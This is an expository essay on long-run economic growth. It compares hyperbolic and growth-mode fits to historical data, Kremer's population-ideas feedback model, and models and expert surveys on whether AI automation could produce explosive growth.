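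The forecast of a doubling time in weeks depends on the CES model's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown that fast. Its growth peaked at about 5 percent a year in the 1960s, a doubling time of roughly 14 years, whereas in the model growth keeps rising towards 12 percent a year over the next two centuries. If the industrial doubling time is instead 15 years, the industrial economy doubled only about 61 times faster than the farming economy. Applying ratios of 61, 152 and 246 to a 15-year doubling time gives a next growth mode that doubles in 3 to 13 weeks. That range is much wider, though the change would still be astonishing.

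The ratios come from only two economic transitions and a comparison with animal brains. Two similar numbers could easily be a coincidence, and one of them depends on a population estimate for two million years ago. Cold Takes regards the projection as a reasonable best guess but accepts that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

Over the very long run, Hanson's modes accelerate much like a hyperbola. Output grew about 480-fold during foraging, and the growth rate then rose 246-fold. Output grew about 190-fold during farming, and the growth rate then rose 144-fold. A smooth scale effect would produce the same increases with B at 0.89 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Roodman points out that an endless series of such modes would also reach infinity in finite time.

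### A hyperbola with random shocks

Earlier researchers usually drew a smooth hyperbola and treated the distance from each data point as error. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer improved on this by predicting each growth rate from the population at the start of the interval. He estimated B at 1.22 for population up to 1960. Roodman objects that Kremer's method adds one random error per interval, whatever its length, and so ignores how an early shock changes the growth that follows it. He instead lets shocks occur at every instant:

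dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is hyperbolic growth, as before. The second, δ·Y, is decay at a constant rate (or growth, if δ is positive), which can represent machines wearing out or knowledge being lost. The last term adds the shocks. In it, dW is a random step, equally likely to be up or down, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Since growth depends on the current level of output, a shock has lasting effects. At Roodman's preferred B, an epidemic that halved output would also cut the hyperbolic part of the growth rate by about a third and delay the doublings that followed.

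He chose the complicated multiplier on dW partly for convenience. With it, the quantity X = Y^(−B) follows a random process that mathematicians know how to solve. Without shocks or decay, X falls along a straight line, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. With shocks, X fluctuates as it falls, and one can calculate the probability that it ever reaches zero and the likely date. The drawback is that the size of the shocks has to follow a fixed formula, which may misrepresent how random history was.

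Roodman's preferred estimate uses data since 10,000 BCE, with one observation per decade after 1950. It gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47 percent. Starting from output in 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account of the work, gives a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side of that date. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output only possible, not nearly certain.

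That range assumes that the equation is right. The results vary more when Roodman changes the data:

- Including population estimates back to 1 million BCE raises B to 0.63 and brings the median date forward to 2041.
- Using those older estimates with yearly data after 1950 lowers B to 0.52 and moves the date to 2060.
- Lowering or raising the older output figures, by up to a factor of about 2.7 for the earliest dates, gives values of B from 0.49 to 0.62 and dates from 2043 to 2050.
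- Fitting population alone moves the date to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

B stays well above zero in all of these fits, so the evidence for acceleration over the whole period doesn't depend on one choice of data. But the model fitted from 1 million BCE implies only about a 2 percent chance that growth would ever take off. Either humanity was extremely lucky or, as Roodman thinks more likely, the same equation does not describe both the time before language and the time after it. The model also fails badly when he applies it to income per person, which becomes infinite by 6600 BCE in the median simulated history.

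### Where the hyperbola misses

If the model were correct, each observation would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the simulated outcomes. Roodman checked this by fitting the model only to data before each date and then simulating forward. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. All four observations since 1990 were at low percentiles. Under the model, the chance of three given consecutive observations all falling above the 90th percentile is one in a thousand, so he concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

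These errors are what one would expect if growth came in modes, with a burst during a transition and steady growth afterwards. Roodman rejected a single exponential rate for all of history, which hardly anyone defends, but he did not test a sequence of growth modes.

The growth rate on a smooth hyperbola is 1 / (B × years left until it reaches infinity). With B = 0.552 and infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been 1 / (0.552 × 28), or about 6.5 percent a year, but it was around 3 percent. The formula only approximates a model with random shocks and decay, but the gap is too large for the approximation to explain.

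The gap arises because the model calculates growth from the level of output and doesn't use the latest growth rate. If B is right but growth starts from the 3.1 percent that the IMF forecasts for 2026, about 59 years remain. Output would then reach infinity around 2085, and growth would reach 30 percent a year around 2078. This adjustment alone delays the explosion by almost four decades without changing the scale effect.

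The date also moves later as new data arrive. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, so the expected infinity went from 31 years away to 28.

### What the infinity means

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because he thinks an infinity shows where a model stops applying because something it left out has become important. He takes this view from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette. He suggests several omissions from his equation that could matter. Inventions take time to develop and spread, whereas the equation lets each one raise growth everywhere at once. People would change how much they save and invest if growth became extremely fast. Production also needs energy and natural resources.

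To illustrate the last point, he simulated an economy with several inputs, including natural resources that production uses up and that renew slowly. At first the resources speed up growth, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years sooner. Then the growing economy exhausts them, and output collapses to nearly zero. A model can therefore reproduce a long acceleration without predicting that output will become infinite.

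Roodman concludes that if the historical pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through artificial intelligence. He also concludes, more generally, that an economy in which growth feeds on itself is unstable, so it could crash as well as boom. This argument depends on B being above zero, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion in 2047, the median date, rather than a century later.

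### Other hyperbolas

Andrey Korotayev's fit looks better still. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, he fits Maddison's estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 with

G = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − t)²

where G is in billions of 1990 dollars. The curve explains 99.86 percent of the variation in the data (R² = 0.9986) and reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. The square corresponds to B = 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate. Korotayev derives it from a model in which population follows a simple hyperbola and income above subsistence rises in proportion to population, so that total output eventually grows with population squared. He presents this as a description of the world only up to the 1970s.

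The curve fits the last two centuries of the period well but is far too low before that. The high R² barely reflects the fit over the first 1,500 years, because it is calculated from squared errors in dollars. Output in 1973 was about $16 trillion, so the twentieth century dominates the result. For the year 1, the formula gives $4.3 billion, or $25 a person using McEvedy and Jones's population estimate of 170 million. Maddison's estimate is $467 a person. For 1500, the formula gives $68 billion, less than a third of the $241 billion that the same two sources imply.

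Korotayev also addresses an objection that applies to any hyperbola fitted to the whole world. A scale effect requires people to share inventions, but the few thousand inhabitants of Tasmania had no contact with Eurasia for millennia. He replies that most people lived in a connected zone across North Africa and Eurasia, where crops, livestock, wheels and metalworking spread. By the first millennium BCE, ironworking could cross the whole zone within a few centuries. This answers the objection about Tasmania, but he also treats the hyperbolic trend itself as evidence that the zone was integrated, which is circular if integration is meant to explain the trend.

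Nielsen plots the reciprocal of population, 1/N, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic with B = 1. He finds three such lines, separated by transitions. The dates of infinity in the table follow from his fitted constants.

| Period | Annual growth at start | Annual growth at end | Population infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 0.010 percent | 0.252 percent | about 100 BCE |
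| 500–1200 CE | 0.066 percent | 0.123 percent | 2013 |
| 1400–1950 CE | 0.157 percent | 1.142 percent | 2037 |

Nielsen concludes that population never took off from stagnation, because its growth was already accelerating along a hyperbola before industrialization and stayed on that curve through the industrial revolution. He also argues that real stagnation would show up as random fluctuations in the data. World population estimates cannot support that argument, because interpolation would make them look smooth even if the actual population had fluctuated widely.

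His segments are also evidence against a single scale effect. On his curves, the world population was about 110 million in 500 BCE and 190 million in 500 CE, yet it grew only about a quarter as fast in 500 CE. The earliest hyperbola would have reached infinity around 100 BCE, but population stopped following it about four centuries earlier. If the ancient estimates are right, population growth has already accelerated hyperbolically once and then slowed, and no new hyperbolic acceleration began for a thousand years.

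### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) is the most thorough challenge to the hyperbola. Ben Garfinkel examines the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and finds very little support for it. Growth clearly increased in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single transition explains that at least as well as a trend going back ten thousand years. He traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He judges the better-grounded archaeological data to be weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He also thinks Kremer's theory overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

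B = 1 means that the growth rate is strictly proportional to size, and Roodman's estimate is well below that. But any B above zero still implies infinite size in finite time, so rejecting B = 1 is not enough to reject hyperbolic growth. The important question is whether the growth rate rose with size at all before 1500.

In McEvedy and Jones's totals, typical world population rose about 63-fold between the period before 4000 BCE and the years 1000 to 1500 CE, and its growth rate rose about tenfold, which corresponds to a B of roughly 0.56. Nearly all of this premodern scale effect depends on the growth rate in the earliest period, which is very low and uncertain. If early growth was instead 0.04 percent a year, as radiocarbon dates suggest for Wyoming, Colorado and Europe, the growth rate only about doubled and B falls to about 0.2, though those regions may not represent the world.

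Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had read a draft, accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 is enough to remove the apparent acceleration. But he thought people should then fall back on whichever hypothesis was more plausible beforehand, which for him was continuous acceleration. Three exponentials need more constants than one hyperbola, so any particular combination of constants is less likely to be right. He suspected that people take growth modes seriously mainly because they traditionally think of the agricultural and industrial revolutions as sudden, which is the kind of loose evidence that Garfinkel distrusts elsewhere.

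Christiano also argued that growth has accelerated fairly continuously since 1500, the only period with good data, and that a model with three constant rates fits this period very badly. This is a fair criticism of models with sudden jumps, but it applies less to Hanson's CES model, in which the industrial transition lasts for centuries, or to Garfinkel's hypothesis that the change happened over the centuries around the industrial revolution. Christiano conceded that the slow growth of recent decades counts against continuous acceleration.

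Christiano objected that Garfinkel's two-exponential fits to the archaeological data put the break at a different time in each region. Random fluctuations around a smooth acceleration can produce the same pattern. Another commenter found discrete changes more convincing because they have concrete explanations, such as the adoption of farming, whereas explanations of continuous growth rely on abstractions like "knowledge" and "capital". Christiano answered that historians have too many such concrete explanations for the last ten thousand years, and that many small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

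Preferring simple models is reasonable when data are poor, but simplicity doesn't make up for bad predictions. On Christiano's argument, the hyperbola remains a plausible description of the distant past, but the argument doesn't explain why growth since the 1970s has been so far below the curve.

### What the curves imply for 2026

The fits make different predictions for growth today. The figures below come from the constants each researcher published, and the figure for Roodman's model uses the smooth approximation above.

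| Fit | Data used | Adjustable constants | Annual growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korotayev: hyperbola | 1–1973 | 2 | none, since output became infinite in 2005 |
| Roodman: hyperbola with shocks | 10,000 BCE–2019 | 4 | 9.0 percent |
| Hanson: three modes, CES | 2,000,000 BCE–2000 | 8 | 5.9 percent |
| Hanson: sum of four exponentials | 2,000,000 BCE–2000 | 8 | 4.7 percent |

The IMF forecasts 3.1 percent growth for 2026, or about 3.8 percent with De Long's allowance for new goods, which is the fairer comparison for Hanson's models. All three models predict growth that is too high. The sum of exponentials comes closest because it is the only one in which the growth rate has almost stopped rising. In Hanson's preferred model and Roodman's hyperbola, the growth rate is still rising in 2026, while actual growth has slowed since the 1960s.

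Another candidate is a sequence of straight lines. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, which get larger only at rare breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong support for the same pattern in American data.

The choice of curve matters most for expectations about the next few decades. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that a sequence of exponential growth modes implies slower growth than a hyperbola while the present mode lasts, but possibly a much sharper jump when it ends. Cold Takes argues that a dramatic acceleration this century is plausible on either reading, since Hanson's and Roodman's projections have similar implications. Their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent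 projections would, because both assume that whatever caused earlier accelerations is still operating, and both draw on largely the same population estimates. If falling birth rates have broken the link between a larger economy and a larger population, as growth since the 1970s suggests, both projections could be wrong for the same reason.

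## Growth theory: why growth would accelerate, and why the acceleration stopped

The mechanism most often proposed for hyperbolic growth is a feedback loop in which more people make more inventions, and better technology then supports more people. On this account, growth should keep accelerating only while every link in the loop holds. The link from better technology to more people failed when richer families began to have fewer children. The main theoretical question about the future is whether machines could take the place of those additional people.

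### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two older ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's assumption that population expands until income per person falls back to the level at which population stops growing. The second, from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, is that everyone has some chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Inventions are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. Designing a plough takes the same work whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million.

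Let P be population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A·P^(1−h)

where h is land's share of output, for which Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate. As in the model of English wages, income per person, here A / P^h, falls as population rises. If income always returns to a subsistence level m, then

P = (A/m)^(1/h)

Better technology therefore raises population and leaves income where it was. Population grows 1/h times as fast as technology. Technology in turn grows in proportion to the number of potential inventors, at a rate g·P, where g is research productivity per person. Hence

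growth rate of P = (g/h)·P

This is von Foerster's equation with a scale effect of 1.

The result applies to the whole population that shares the same inventions, so it doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was much richer than the more populous Zaire because it was better at using technology, wherever it came from. He also considers the objection that crowding makes people poorer and poor people invent less. If land's share of output is one-third, extra people would slow technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In any case, income in a Malthusian world stays roughly constant over the long run.

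### The time series and the separated regions

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990, using population estimates from Deevey, McEvedy and Jones, and the United Nations. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth 0.524 percentage points higher (standard error 0.026). The intercept was close to zero, as the model requires, and population explained 92 percent of the variation in growth. The table compares the regression with his data.

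| Period beginning | Population (millions) | Annual growth from the regression | Annual growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.02 percent | 0.14 percent |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09 percent | 0.06 percent |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14 percent | 0.19 percent |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 percent | 0.25 percent |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47 percent | 0.58 percent |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 percent | 2.02 percent |
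| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 percent | 1.81 percent |

For today's 8.3 billion people, the regression gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, more than four times the actual rate.

As with Korotayev's curve, recent data dominate this result. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the coefficient hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent. The coefficient is also uncertain, since it doubled to 1.11 when he used only data since 200 BCE, in periods of about 200 years. He expected some increase, however, because growth speeds up within a long period.

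Kremer argued that errors in the population figures bias the data against his theory. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too high, so low population appears to cause fast growth. This is true of random errors, but McEvedy and Jones chose their low figure for the year 1 partly to fit a rising curve, and that choice favors his theory.

His second test avoids this problem because it doesn't need ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges, cutting off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If all four regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest. The last column shows population density according to Kremer's model, which he calibrated to match the Old World.

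| Region | Land (million square km) | People per square km around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, the regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

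Those odds assume that, without a population effect, every order would be equally likely. But a larger landmass also has more climates and more species to domesticate, so size could help even if the number of inventors made no difference. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density, and to match the Old World it needs a population effect about six times as strong as the regression's. Kremer blames some of this on poor data and on differences in land quality. The comparison supports some benefit from size, at least among isolated groups, but provides little evidence of how large the scale effect is.

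### How the loop broke

In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration eventually stops. The simple version assumes that population responds immediately to better technology, but people can have and raise only so many children. As population grows, technology improves faster and faster, until population can no longer keep up and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, extra income helps more children survive, but at higher incomes families choose to have fewer. Kremer cites research attributing this choice to longer education and the rising value of parents' time, especially women's. Population growth therefore peaks and declines even though food is plentiful. *Growth Over the Very Long Run* includes a similar link between people and ideas in a quantitative model in which parents choose how many children to have.

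The fall in birth rates as countries grow richer is part of what demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates it to about 1880 and argues that it broke the loop, because more output no longer led to more people. Growth in income per person in the most advanced economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. But in Kremer's data, world population growth kept rising until the 1960s, when it reached 2 percent a year.

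The break had such a large effect because ideas also became harder to find. Roodman cites evidence from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that the returns to research spending have fallen over the last century. Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones a more general equation that allows for this:

dA/dt = g·P^λ·A^φ

Here λ measures how strongly research output rises with population, and φ measures how much existing technology helps new discoveries. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If φ is below 1, each 1 percent improvement in technology takes more research than the last.

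This alone doesn't prevent hyperbolic growth. As long as population responds to technology as Malthus supposed, the scale effect is

B = λ − h·(1 − φ)

Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that φ = 0. With λ = 1 and land's share at one-third, B is still two-thirds.

Once population grows at its own rate, n, regardless of output, technology growth settles at a constant rate of λ·n/(1 − φ). Kremer shows that a single pair of values, λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, can describe both eras. Under Malthusian conditions, they give B = 1. With population growing at 1 percent a year independently of output, they give technology growth of 2 percent a year. He chose the values to match these two facts, so the match doesn't test the theory, but it does show that growth could switch from hyperbolic to exponential without any change in how people invent things.

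If population stops growing, the same equation implies that growth in technology will fall towards zero. Davidson points out that over the last 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, but growth in income per person has stayed constant. He expects the number of researchers to grow more slowly as population growth declines, and considers economic stagnation this century highly plausible.

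### Steady growth as a puzzle and as evidence

Roodman argues that theory explains acceleration more easily than it explains steady growth. In the standard textbook model, investment alone cannot sustain growth, because each extra machine adds less output than the last when the number of workers is fixed. Long-run growth in income per person comes entirely from technology, and the modeller assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. Davidson examined studies that project world output to 2100 and found that most make this assumption. When Roodman lets output determine every input, including technology and population, steady positive growth almost never occurs.

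Jones's equation offers an answer, since steady population growth produces steady technological growth. Roodman calls population growth the most plausible ultimate source of constant growth, but notes that it has not been constant in the United States, where it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Income per person nevertheless continued to grow at an average of 1.7 percent a year. Its growth may have stayed steady because the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. That can't continue indefinitely, since the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent.

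Even without a satisfying theory, a century of steady growth is evidence against a continuing hyperbola. Growing at 2 percent a year, income per person in the most advanced economies has risen about twelvefold since 1900. Their total output rose by more, because population also grew. With Roodman's estimated scale effect of 0.55, a twelvefold rise in output should have made growth almost four times as fast. Instead, growth in income per person did not speed up, and recent data suggest that it is slowing. Growth has been steadiest in the United States, but no other rich country shows anything close to a fourfold acceleration either.

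Davidson would forecast the near future mainly from the recent trend, and would give the longer record more weight for more distant dates. He thinks 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another acceleration. That seems right if something new restores the feedback loop. Steady growth is strong evidence that the old loop has stopped working, but we can infer little from it about an economy in which machines do people's work.

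### Machines in place of people

A human population cannot double in a year, however rich it becomes, but an economy can build machines as fast as its factories and materials allow. Davidson argues that if AI could replace people in both production and research, a new loop would form. More ideas would lead to more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas.

The simplest case has complete automation and fixed technology. If machines can do every task, output needs no labour, and doubling the machines doubles output:

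Y = A·K

K is the stock of capital and A is now the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy invests a fraction i of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, then

dK/dt = i·Y − d·K

growth rate = i·A − d

This is exponential growth, and its speed depends on how much output each dollar of capital produces. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy that invests 20 percent of output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year and initially has capital worth two and a half years of output. These figures give A = 0.4 and growth of 3 percent a year, so complete automation would not by itself make growth fast. The table shows the annual output per dollar of capital that faster growth would require.

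| Annual growth | Investing 20 percent of output | Investing 50 percent | Investing 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $0.40 | $0.16 | $0.10 |
| 30 percent | $1.56 | $0.62 | $0.39 |
| 100 percent | $3.72 | $1.49 | $0.93 |

At today's $0.40 of output per dollar of capital, an economy that needed no workers and reinvested 80 percent of its output would grow by about 31 percent a year. But human workers help produce that $0.40. Machines that replaced them would add to the capital, so output per dollar would be lower unless those machines were cheap. Whether $0.93 is realistic depends on actual production times and costs, which cannot be derived from growth theory.

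Improving technology makes the growth rate itself rise. If A improved at a constant rate from outside the economy, growth would accelerate without limit but output would never become infinite at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth requires feedback, for example if a fixed share of output pays for research:

dA/dt = c·Y^λ·A^φ

where c sets the productivity of research. Ignoring wear and tear, dividing this equation by the one for capital and integrating shows that A eventually rises in proportion to K^(λ/(2−λ−φ)), provided that λ + φ is below 2. The growth rate is proportional to A, so it rises with the size of the economy, as on a hyperbola.

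Growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas become much harder to find. Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research. If the productivity of capital rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, A then rises with the cube root of capital, and the scale effect on output is 0.25. With a scale effect this small, output would take about 135 years to become infinite if growth started at 3 percent a year, and about 15 years if it started at 30 percent.

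Many economists have studied models of this kind. Jones and Tonetti build on one by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), in which machines gradually take over tasks. In that model, the tasks not yet automated can hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI automates all production of both goods and ideas. Roodman cites Hanson (2001) on the possibility that AI could permanently change the growth rate. Jones and Tonetti also list 2025 work by the research group Epoch AI among the studies that find explosive growth possible.

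Davidson wrote his report to check forecasts by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra put the chance of AI that raises world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Davidson concludes that economics gives no good reason to dismiss such forecasts, and that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. In a later review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. According to a summary by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Erdil and Besiroglu allow for regulatory and physical limits and for problems in making AI do what people intend.

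These probabilities are judgments, and the models cannot confirm them. Davidson himself lists the objections that growth of 30 percent is far outside historical experience and that no sector of the economy shows signs of explosive growth. The equations show what would follow if machines could do everything, but not when that will happen or how the economy behaves while people still do part of the work.

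### Tasks that stay slow

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement over AI and growth to what economists call weak links. If every task is essential, the slowest ones limit total output, however fast the others become. Jones, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that the computer on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

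The CES formula that Hanson used for transitions between growth modes can also describe weak links, if its exponent a is negative. The exponent depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another:

a = (e − 1)/e

When e is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti use e = 0.3, which gives a = −7/3.

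Suppose that an economy consists of 100 equally important tasks. Machines multiply the output of 95 of them by x, while the output of the other five stays the same. Total output, starting from 1, becomes

Y = (0.95·x^a + 0.05)^(1/a)

| Output of the 95 tasks multiplied by | Total output, e = 0.3 | Total output, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 3.5 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 | 3.6 times | 16.8 times |
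| infinity | 3.6 times | 20 times |

With e = 0.3, making 95 percent of tasks free raises output only 3.6-fold, and almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in productivity at those tasks. If the change took 40 years, it would add a little over 3 percentage points to annual growth. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people improved at the remaining 5 percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include comforting an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

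The result depends heavily on what the displaced workers do. If people originally did all 100 tasks and everyone moved to the last five without any loss of skill, each of those five would have 20 times as much labour. Output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold, which over 40 years would add about 11 percentage points a year to growth. Retraining and limited demand for particular skills would keep the actual gain below this, but the 3.6-fold figure is too pessimistic as a long-run estimate because it assumes that nobody moves. Jones and Tonetti's full growth model does allow labour to concentrate on the tasks that remain.

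There is good evidence that e is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average estimate of 0.3 for substitution between capital and labour. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, these figures are upper limits for substitution between tasks. They also show that computers' share of income in American private business fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power rose enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

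They then ask how much automation contributed to past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Had businesses stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in American total factor productivity since then would have been lost. The weakest part of this estimate is the history of automation, which they obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each year. If automation actually proceeded half as fast, the minimum gap in improvement rates falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

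They simulate two futures. In the first, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in American private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above its previous trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

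Slow tasks therefore delay an explosion in these models, but prevent it only if some can never be automated or if feedback from ideas is too weak. Jones and Tonetti's measure of this feedback is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers, and growth explodes if it is above 1. At 0.95, with population growing at 1 percent a year, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, though only after a very long transition. At 0.90, it would reach 9 percent. The history of automation is uncertain enough that the difference between 0.90 and 1.00 is well within the likely error, so the model is more informative about the next few decades than about long-run growth.

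*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) similarly argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Daron Acemoglu (2024) is more pessimistic about the near term. According to Karger and colleagues, he estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because many of the tasks it can affect are of low value or can't yet be reliably automated. Using different assumptions, Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both estimates concern partial automation, so they don't contradict the models in which machines do everything.

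The case against fast growth also extends beyond production. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion, and that AI capabilities are already advancing explosively. But they argue that double-digit growth requires several other things as well:

- Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and AI must also automate research.
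- Consumers must keep spending heavily on automated goods, instead of shifting to personal services or things that use scarce physical inputs.
- There must be buyers for the extra output, and firms must invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the gain.

They consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Their point about spending matters more for total output than for physical production. A highly automated industrial sector could grow very fast while remaining a small part of GDP, if most spending went to services that only people could provide.

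### What economists expect

The newest surveys mostly concern the near future or cover only the direction of AI's effects. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists questioned at the end of November expect American growth to continue and think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that in a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, published in October, 54 percent expect many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years.

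Karger and colleagues provide the most detailed long-range forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists and forecasters with exceptionally accurate records. The economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. They also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049.

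| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| AI specialists | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median estimate for the 90th percentile was only 7 percent. They cited slow adoption, demographic pressures and possible infrastructure bottlenecks as reasons for caution. They gave the scenario a probability of 14 percent, which may now be too low given the progress that Moll and Imas describe. But raising that probability would not change their estimates of what would happen in the scenario.

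An older survey that Davidson discusses had similar results. On average, the experts forecast that world income per person would grow 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth would average less than 5 percent. Davidson objected that the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and mentioned no mechanism, such as advanced AI, that could produce much faster growth. Karger and colleagues described such AI in detail, and economists still did not forecast explosive growth. Their sample was small and their questions covered only the United States. But disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the variation in the experts' long-run forecasts than disagreement about how quickly AI would improve.

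## Productivity statistics: whether information technology began a new regime

If information technology had begun a new growth regime, the growth rate of the whole economy would have risen by a large factor and stayed high. An industry contributes to total growth only in proportion to its size, so fast progress in one industry is not enough. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year on average between 1940 and 2012. But an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows by 10 percent a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to total growth.

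The increase should also be about as large as those in earlier transitions. The smallest speed-up in Hanson's models is fourfold, which would raise world growth from about 3 percent a year to about 13 percent. World growth has instead been slower since its peak in the 1960s, when few businesses owned a computer. A smaller or delayed shift could still be visible in productivity statistics, and the longest and most detailed of these are American.

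### From Solow's puzzle to the slowdown

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American businesses had been buying computers for three decades, but growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) had roughly halved since 1973. Part of the explanation is that computers were still a tiny part of the equipment people worked with. By Nordhaus's figures, computers and their peripherals made up only 0.7 percent of the private capital stock in 1990.

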